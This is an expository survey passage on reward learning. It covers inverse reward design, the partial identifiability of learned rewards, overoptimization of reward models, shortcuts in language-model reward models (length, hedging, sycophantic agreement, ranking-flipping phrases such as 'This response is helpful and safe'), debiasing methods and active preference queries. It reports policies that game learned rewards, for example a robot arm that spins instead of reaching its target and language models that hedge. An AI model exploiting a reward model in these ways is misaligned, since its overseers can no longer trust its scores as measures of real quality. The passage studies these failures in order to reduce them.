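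The learned automata still differed from the intended one, mostly on sequences that could hardly occur on that map within the 15-step planning limit. Automata that differ only on such sequences fit the demonstrations equally well. For the same reason, if the map lacks a certain kind of hazard, demonstrations on it can't show that the robot should avoid that hazard, and the learner can infer this only from its prior or from other information.

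### A written reward as evidence

Rewards written by hand also have this problem, because the designer writes them with particular environments in mind. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, therefore treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, and infers a probability distribution over the true reward.

Suppose the designer of the recharging robot tests a reward on a map without lava. A vector $\phi$ counts the features of a path, such as its length and the number of water and lava tiles it touches, and a reward is a vector of weights $w$ on those features. The designer writes the weights $\tilde{w}$, while the true weights are $w^*$. In the training environment $\tilde{M}$, a robot that pursues the written reward produces average feature counts $\tilde{\phi}$. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards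 that lead to good behaviour in training:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that the true weights are $w$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without it, weights that score all behaviour highly would seem to explain any design. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each possible reward, so the researchers approximate it. In one of their methods, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

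On a map without lava, every path touches zero lava tiles, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde{Z}(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior, whatever weight the designer wrote down.

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a route across a lava tile saves four steps, each step costs 1, and the robot draws possible lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 from the posterior. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximizes average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the worst sampled weights $w_i$ at each state $s_t$ on a path $\xi$:

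$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t \in \xi}\min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t).$$

The shortcut now has a penalty of 10 and saves only 4, so the robot goes around. This method needs a reference point because the choice of where to set each feature's zero can change which option looks worst. In tests, the best reference was the average of the features seen in training, which favours paths similar to those in training.

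The researchers tested the method on grids of dirt and grass, with lava on 5% of the test map and none on the training map. In the simplest versions, where the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. They also tested a version with two sensors whose readings agreed in training. On the test map, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The cautious robot preferred the target on which both sensors agreed.

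In harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numerical measurements of each tile. The method worked about as well when the designer's reward depended directly on those measurements. When a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. All the designers were simulated. The method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward, and a linear reward on badly chosen features cannot provide one.

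The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would help, and active versions of inverse reward design develop this idea.

### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

A shortage of demonstrations is not the only thing that can cause errors in a learned reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) assume unlimited data from a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the learner supposes, then ask which rewards would still produce identical data. If several would, the reward is only partially identifiable, and more data of the same type cannot distinguish between them.

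One common model is a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited runs from such a demonstrator leave exactly three kinds of change to the reward undetected. The first concerns moves that no run could ever include, whose rewards can be anything. The second is potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 on a drying tile and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains 9 when it steps onto the tile and loses 10 when it leaves a step later. After discounting, that loss is also worth 9, so the visit changes nothing overall.

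The third kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the robot moves left along the edge of the lava, and the wind pushes it in with probability 1/32. Rewards of 0 for the intended tile and −32 for the lava average −1, as do rewards of −2 and +30. The demonstrator would act the same way under either pair, so we cannot tell from the runs whether landing in lava is good or bad.

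This ambiguity does not matter if the robot uses the learned reward on the same grid with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all the remaining rewards then rank every policy in the same order. A demonstrator who never makes a mistake reveals less. Even if the runs include every optimal action, they identify the best policies but generally not how the other policies rank, which could mislead a robot that fails to find an optimal one. Mistakes help because their frequency shows how much worse they are than the best action. Skalse and Abate caution that real people do not match any of these models exactly.

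### A change in the environment

The guarantee fails when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, for example, used a standard algorithm to learn a reward for recharging and avoiding lava. The reward worked on the original map, but after they removed one recharge tile, the path with the highest reward went through lava. The formula "never touch lava, and recharge" still describes the task on the new map.

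For the robot at the edge of the lava, suppose the wind becomes stronger and pushes it in half the time. The two rewards, identical in training, now give opposite advice:

| Reward for the intended tile | Reward for the lava | Average when the wind wins 1 time in 32 | Average when the wind wins 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −32 | −1 | −16 |
| −2 | +30 | −1 | +14 |

The training data fix one weighted average of two unknown rewards, and the stronger wind calls for a different weighted average. Two such equations always have a solution, so for any value chosen in the new environment, not just +14, some reward takes that value and fits the data perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every action whose possible outcomes change in probability. If these probabilities change for enough actions, the data place essentially no constraint on the learned reward in the new environment.

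A small change is enough. Rewards of −16 and +464 fit the training data, but they again average +14 if the wind wins 1 time in 16 instead of 1 in 32. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, rewards that fit the original data can be as far apart as 1. The same is true after a change in the discount factor, if the robot's actions affect where it goes. In the drying tile example, a new discount factor of 0.5 turns the visit into a net gain of 4, and a larger $\Phi$ could make the gain outweigh the actual task.

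These theorems show that the data cannot guarantee a good result, though a learned reward may still work. The outcome depends on how the learner chooses among the rewards that fit the data, and a rule that looks sensible may not help. In the wind example, the fitting rewards with the smallest sum of squares are about −1.03 for the intended tile and −0.03 for the lava. Because the lava has the higher reward, a stronger wind would increase the robot's expected reward.

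Stronger assumptions about the reward can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, assuming that the reward depends only on the current tile and the action, not on where the robot lands, rules out shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note that this assumption may be false, and that some potential shaping usually remains possible even when it is true.

Different data can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Most of the sources they study, including comparisons between behaviours, leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they suggest collecting data in several environments. In the wind example, demonstrations at a second wind speed would supply a second equation and, apart from potential shaping, determine both rewards. More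 demonstrations at the first wind speed would only repeat the first equation.

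## Reward models trained on preference comparisons

Comparisons include failures, which demonstrations rarely show. A person who picks the better of two attempts also identifies the worse one, and can often do this without being able to perform the task. A reward model learns from many such judgements to score any single attempt.

The usual way to fit this function is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If attempts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model gives the probability that a person prefers B as

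$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For each comparison, the training loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model scores option A at 1 and option B at 2, it gives B a 73% probability of being chosen. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chose B and 1.31 if they chose A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the loss.

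This loss gives weight to any feature that accompanies preferred answers, whether or not it was the reason for the preference. Consider a reward model that adds up two weighted features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. After each comparison, training changes a feature's weight in proportion to

$$(1 - P)\,(x_{\text{preferred}} - x_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where x is the value of the feature. Suppose every preferred answer is correct and has 200 words, and every rejected answer is wrong and has 100. Both features differ by 1, so if the two weights start at zero, they stay equal throughout training. If training stops when both are 1, preferred answers score 3 and rejected ones score 1, which ranks every comparison of this kind correctly. But a wrong answer of 400 words scores 4. To separate the two features, the data would need a comparison such as a short correct answer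 against a long wrong one.

A reward model can also learn to reward length because people do prefer longer answers. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gives the longer answer an advantage of about 0.41. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) treats this as a problem of biased labels, and gives the example of a preference for answers that match a user's views. In such cases the reward model fits people's judgements accurately, but those judgements differ from the intended property.

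### Accurate reward models, failed robots

Tien and colleagues, who trained the feeding robot whose reward model confused signed and absolute distance, also trained a two-jointed arm to reach a target and a robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each simulation had a true reward, which they hid from the learner and used to label the comparisons and judge the final behaviour. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. Pairing every attempt with every other gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

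| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models ranked held-out comparisons, which came from 60 separate attempts, about as well as the training comparisons. Their errors are a case of misidentification because they lie outside the kind of behaviour that both sets contain. Reinforcement learning did find policies with high learned rewards. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward but −27 under the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

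To illustrate the feeding error, let y be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Rewards of y and −|y| are identical when y is negative or zero. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the first reward is +10 and the second is −10. The spoon was behind the face in few of the recorded states, so the comparisons barely distinguished the two rewards.

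The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. The speed of its joints has no direct effect on the true reward, but higher speeds coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recorded attempts, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected the held-out comparisons, because the arm never spun so fast in the recorded attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised the speed until the learned reward for speed outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

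Tien and colleagues call inputs such as joint speed distractor features. Removing them all from the reaching task greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained. Removal did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model needs the input it misuses, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Missing inputs also cause errors. In one version of the feeding task, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time, but success fell to 4% when information about the food was removed from the reward model's inputs. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food in its own inputs, so a reward model may need information that the policy does not.

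More comparisons of the same kind helped on some tasks more than others. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, while success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. Scratching improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a successful scratch had occurred. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough for the learned reward to roughly match the true one.

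Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues suggested asking for new comparisons during training and ran a preliminary test of this.

### How optimization makes the errors matter

Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to lead a policy to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. Tien and colleagues measured their reward models' error with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that depends on the states used to compare them. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded states (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the states that reinforcement learning visited (0.71 against 0.60). Choosing between the two by their fit to the recorded data would have meant picking the wrong one.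 The researchers also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the recorded states, but the policy exploited the penalty as well and did even worse.

The classic measurements for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against a small model's score (the proxy score) and tracked the large model's score (the reference score). The reference score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

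The researchers measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The reference score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reverse it. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the reference score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the highest reference score is 1.25, reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n curve to data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

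Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak reference score and reduced the decline after it. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the reference score at any given KL distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

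Random errors alone would not necessarily make the reference score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the reference score and independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the reference score's variance. Each additional point of proxy score then corresponds to 0.75 more points of reference score on average, so optimization is less efficient than it would be without noise, but more of it still helps. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed decline that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy has other kinds of error, such as a relationship to the reference score that no longer holds at extreme scores.

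Training methods that adjust the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Similar declines occur when the specification is a written rubric.

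### Shortcuts in language-model reward models

A shortcut is a feature that helps predict people's choices in the training data but is not part of what they want. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in five reward models, four of them close to the best available at the time. Most of their tests use questions with known answers, which let them change a response's style without changing its correctness.

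| Shortcut | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Lengthen a correct solution to a maths problem | An older model favoured the longer version; several newer ones penalized it |
| Confidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Position | Move the correct answer within a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% |
| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the model gets right | The model favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases |
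| Model style | Correlate rewards with how typical a response is of a particular language model | Weak on average, but 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some language models |

The length result shows that developers can overcorrect when they use the training data to remove a shortcut. They had selected the newer models' training comparisons to remove the preference for long answers, but some of those models ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones.

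Test data can contain the same shortcuts as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test for reward models, for superficial features that predict which response is labelled as better. Without any features being specified in advance, it found length and formatting in one category and refusal phrases in another, where apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. A reward model that relied on such features would score well on those questions. UNMASK found no shortcut in a third category, but there may be one that it could not express.

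Another benchmark, RM-Bench, separates content from presentation. In its Easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate presentation, and in its Hard pairs the worse answer does. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Bradley–Terry model on comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. The trained model ranked 91.9% of the Easy pairs correctly but only 13.6% of the Hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have relied heavily on presentation.

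### Removing a named shortcut

According to *From Constitutions to Control*, most remedies either target one particular bias or require someone to specify the shortcut first. If developers can measure the shortcut, they can add a penalty for it to the training loss. PRISM, a method from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, counts characters and distinct words, and has GPT-4o rate attributes such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. It then changes the Bradley–Terry loss to

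$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 C.$$

K is large when the two answers have similar shortcut features. The loss then requires a wider gap between their rewards, which puts more emphasis on comparisons that the shortcuts cannot explain. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the rewards and each shortcut feature across a batch of answers.

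PRISM reduced the correlations of reward with length, tone and sycophancy to nearly zero. Yet it ranked only 46.9% of RM-Bench's Hard pairs correctly, while another model of the same size reached 53.0%. Zero correlation is also a questionable target, because better answers may be longer on some questions. The attributes that GPT-4o rated for the penalty included helpfulness, which people presumably want to reward. Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal, that length should make no difference when correctness is held fixed.

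Their own method works on a reward model that has already been trained. A model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers, and took the difference as the direction of hedging, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction before the model computed the reward:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

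Using the direction for length reduced the correlation between length and reward in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also worked for hedging and, in most of the models, for position. It failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The researchers didn't find a simple fix for model style either.

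Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress individual neurons that respond to biases chosen in advance, and need to edit fewer than 2% of them. Because neurons often respond to several things at once, other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the list h as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any response. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, compare answers that differ in style, find the features that respond to the difference and suppress them. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by 7.3 points on average across six reward models.

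*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the same tool to counter edits that preserve an answer's meaning but reverse the model's ranking. One edit adds a warning to the better answer and "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. Another replaces a few influential words with synonyms. The researchers trained a small correction, a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, to restore the right order for edited pairs and stay near zero for unedited ones.

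On comparisons about harmlessness, the correction restored 81.3% of the rankings that added phrases had reversed in one leading reward model, but only 20.5% of those that synonyms had reversed. An added phrase activates a few distinctive features, while synonyms slightly change many. The method needs examples of the kind of edit that triggers the faulty feature, but nobody has to name the feature.

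### When nobody has named the shortcut

Zhou and colleagues try to keep shortcuts out of the comparisons by having a language model correct a poor answer with as few changes as possible. For example, a rejected answer tells a programmer to use `L[0]` to get the last element of a list, and the corrected one has the same wording but uses `L[-1]`. Length and style are almost identical, so they cannot explain why one answer is better. Together with two other changes to training, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 13.6% to 32.2%, which is still worse than guessing. When training started from existing labelled comparisons, a plain Bradley–Terry model scored 43.2% and the full method scored 42.0%.

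*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the reward. It has to predict people's choices, with a penalty on the amount of information it keeps. An additional network learns to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. A final component has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which prevents the method from discarding information.

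To test CausalRM, researchers planted a shortcut in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, both kinds of answer had the phrase equally often. Compared with models trained on the original data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM. Without the planted shortcut, CausalRM's gains over the standard model were smaller. On dialogue, its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 70.6% for the standard model.

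The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but its training objective cannot by itself distinguish a shortcut that predicts people's choices from a genuine reason for them, because both help the causal part make its predictions. The limit on information probably explains much of the method's resistance to the planted phrase, since an earlier method with such a limit but no split lost only 4.0 points in the same test. The phrase also didn't always mark the preferred answer, so some comparisons contradicted it. If it had come before every preferred answer and no rejected one, the comparisons would have given the model no reason to ignore it. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can recover the genuine factors even without a measurement of the spurious ones, but the proof relies on assumptions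 about how those factors produce the text.

A different approach leaves the shortcut in the reward model and makes it harder to exploit. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that many questions have several equally good answers. If a question asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, since Farah won the men's doubles. One reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms reward a response for scoring above the average of its batch, so a policy can learn from this difference even though it is unrelated to correctness.

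One method replaces exact reward scores with a few levels. It runs the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of the model's units each time, and uses the variation to estimate how likely two responses are to have nearly equal rewards. It then groups responses that are probably equivalent and gives each group a whole number according to its rank, so score differences within a group have no effect on training.

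In one experiment, 80% of the comparisons were about whether a response followed instructions and 20% rewarded hedging. A policy trained on the exact scores eventually answered a riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino", and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept following instructions. With four existing reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and training took about 15% longer. Viswanathan and colleagues found no significant losses, but each result averages only three runs. In one case the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant.

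Grouping does not require anyone to know the shortcut, but it assumes that the shortcut affects the score less than real differences in quality do. That assumption fails for a model like the one that ranked only 13.6% of the Hard pairs correctly, where presentation often outweighed content, so grouping would leave many of those errors in place. The researchers also had to use 13 handwritten prompts to choose, for each reward model, how close two rewards must be to count as equal. They tested only one language model and one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

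## Choosing which preferences to ask about

The feeding robot's reward model went wrong because few of its comparisons showed the spoon behind the patient's head. A learner can look for the kinds of comparisons its data lack and ask a person to judge them. Active preference learning algorithms use the answers so far to choose each new question. Most work on these algorithms aims to learn a reward from fewer answers, but they can also reduce overfitting if they choose questions that separate features which have always occurred together.

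### One round of questions

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give a procedure for a robot whose reward is a weighted sum, w · φ, of a behaviour's features φ. The learner does not know the weights w, so it keeps a belief p(w), a probability distribution over possible weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw sample weights from the belief (1,000 in their experiments).
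2. Use the samples to score many pairs of behaviours by how informative a comparison would be. Bıyık and Sadigh generated 500,000 pairs in advance.
3. Show a person the best pair, A and B, and record I = +1 if they prefer A and I = −1 if they prefer B.
4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule.

The update is

$$p(w \mid I) \propto \frac{1}{1+\exp(-I\, w\cdot\psi)}\;p(w), \qquad \psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B),$$

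where the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's answer. Only the difference ψ matters, so a question reveals nothing about a feature that has the same value in both behaviours.

### Scoring a question

Bıyık and Sadigh score pairs by volume removal. Multiplying the belief by the probability of an answer reduces its total, or volume, before the learner rescales it to 1. The score is the expected reduction from whichever answer removes less:

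$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(I{=}{+}1\mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(I{=}{-}1\mid w)]\big\}.$$

Information gain instead measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. With H for entropy, it equals

$$H(I) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(I \mid w)\big].$$

The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the weights, for example when a person has no clear preference.

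This kind of sampling is hard with neural networks because they have so many weights, so researchers often train several reward models and look for pairs on which the models disagree. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) calculates this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that score the first option in the pair higher.

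To compare the three scores, suppose the feeding robot's reward depends only on where the spoon stops. Let y again be its position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth. The learner considers three rewards equally likely:

- Closeness: −|y|
- Forward: y
- Mixed: three quarters of Closeness plus one quarter of Forward

The percentages below are the probabilities that a person prefers the first option under each reward.

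| Question | Closeness | Forward | Mixed | Volume removal | Information gain | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm in front, or 5 cm in front? | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.02 | 0 bits | 0 |
| At the mouth, or 4 cm behind? | 98% | 2% | 88% | 0.37 | 0.69 bits | 0.22 |
| At the mouth, or 0.1 cm behind? | 52% | 48% | 51% | 0.50 | 0.001 bits | 0.22 |

The first question resembles most of the robot's original data. The three rewards are identical in front of the face, so no number of such comparisons would change the robot's belief. The second question separates Forward from the other two. If the person prefers the mouth, the probability of Forward drops from 33% to 1%, while Closeness rises to 52% and Mixed to 47%.

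Only information gain ranks the second question clearly first. Volume removal favours the third question, whose options are nearly tied under every reward. Either answer to that question removes about half the volume, but in almost equal shares from all three rewards, so the learner learns almost nothing. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses information gain instead, because earlier work had found cases where volume removal fails. Disagreement gives the second and third questions the same score because it counts the models' votes and ignores how strong their preferences are.

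### Tests on confused rewards

New comparisons do not always correct a reward model, even when they show the behaviour it wrongly favours. Tien and colleagues tested this over 50 rounds. In each round, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, labelled every pairing of these attempts with each other and with the original ones, added the comparisons to the data, and trained the reward model and policy a little further. At the end, the reward model still had a very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. The researchers did not select the most informative comparisons, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would have helped.

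Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested ways of choosing questions about a fixed set of recordings. In three of their six simulated tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In a recording of a successful trip, the water therefore settles at the goal, and a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. Comparing a stop at the goal with a stop elsewhere would distinguish reaching the goal from still water, but the researchers limited low-scoring attempts to 10% of the recordings, so randomly chosen questions seldom make that comparison.

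Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of attempts. It uses information gain to choose which attempt to add next, and finds that attempt's place by asking for comparisons with attempts already in the list. Finding a place in a list of 30 takes about five questions if the answers are reliable. The position implies a comparison with every other attempt in the list, and IMPEC adds these comparisons to the training data too. A wrong answer could put an attempt in the wrong place and create many false comparisons. The researchers tested only low levels of error.

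All methods had the same number of questions, 300 or 600 depending on the task. The table shows average true returns over five runs:

| Task | Random questions | Information gain on pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, with water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava, with water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
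| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door, usually in the top wall | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Choosing individual pairs by information gain or volume removal gave no reliable improvement over random questions. IMPEC did better on the first four tasks, but there were so few runs that the evidence is weak on all but the fourth (p = 0.01, against 0.08 to 0.10 on the others). In a separate test with 25 runs per method, the final policy failed in 2 runs with IMPEC and 6 with random questions. It also failed in 6 runs when the learner chose pairs by information gain but kept no ranked list, and in 4 when the learner kept the list but chose attempts at random. The ranking may therefore matter as much as the selection, but differences of two to four runs could be due to chance.

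Choosing questions at random also worked, but it took 1,500 comparisons to make the results as consistent as IMPEC's. With 900, some runs still failed. Chen and colleagues describe 1,500 as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only its 150 initial comparisons. IMPEC asked 300 questions in all, so it needed one-fifth as many human answers.

### No criterion wins everywhere

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared six ways of choosing questions for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. The robot recorded new behaviour throughout training, and simulated teachers answered up to 1,000 or 2,000 questions about short clips. The six methods were:

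- random choice
- disagreement among three reward models
- the entropy of a single model's prediction
- coverage, which spreads the questions over different kinds of behaviour
- disagreement followed by coverage
- entropy followed by coverage

In B-Pref, choosing questions by disagreement or entropy led to the best walking over ten runs. Choosing them by coverage was slower to compute and did no better than choosing at random. This is surprising if gaps in the data cause reward models to fail, but B-Pref did not plant any misleading features, so asking about unusual cases may have corrected little.

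When the teacher could call two clips equally good, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other methods but still led to higher returns. A tie can therefore be useful. If a model confidently predicts that one clip is better, a tie corrects that prediction.

Shin and colleagues chose questions from fixed recordings and found less consistent gains. They first replaced the true rewards in 17 standard datasets with a constant, which barely affected the resulting policies in most of them. Only five datasets showed a large enough drop to be useful for testing reward learning. Choosing questions by disagreement among several models led to better policies than choosing at random on four of these five, and choosing by information gain led to better policies on three. Random questions did best on a traffic-merging task, scoring 110 against 89 for disagreement and 92 for information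 gain, on a scale where a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Each score is an average of three runs.

How uncertainty was estimated also mattered. Shin and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute, which randomly switches off parts of a single model. With this method, both criteria often did worse than choosing questions at random.

### Questions that make no difference to behaviour

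After the person in the spoon example prefers having the spoon at the mouth to having it 4 cm behind, Closeness and Mixed remain almost equally likely. The learner could ask whether 20 cm in front is better than 30 cm behind. The first is better under Closeness and the second under Mixed, so the answer would provide 0.97 bits of information on average, close to the maximum of 1 for a question with two answers. But a robot that maximizes either reward brings the spoon to the mouth, so the answer would not change what it does.

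Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that information gain often wastes questions like this because it treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. Their alternative starts with a measure f of how similarly two rewards behave. If the learner knew the true reward, it could choose questions that bring its own reward closer to it. Since it does not, it draws two rewards from its belief and lets one stand in for the true reward. It asks the question Q that maximizes

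$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \sim p(w \mid Q, q)}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]\Big],$$

where q is the person's answer. If f records only whether two rewards lead to the same best stopping place, the learner sees almost nothing to gain from separating Closeness and Mixed.

The researchers tested three versions of f, which compare rewards by the answers they predict, by EPIC distance, or by the relative scores they give to a set of behaviours. In one test, a learner asked about a feeding robot with one type of arm but needed a reward for another. In another test, it asked about comments from an online forum for veterinary questions but had to judge comments about philosophy. The new method learned rewards that transferred up to 85% better than those from information gain. All the answers came from simulated people, and for the forum comments the "true" rewards were random weights on 11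 features, such as readability and sentiment.

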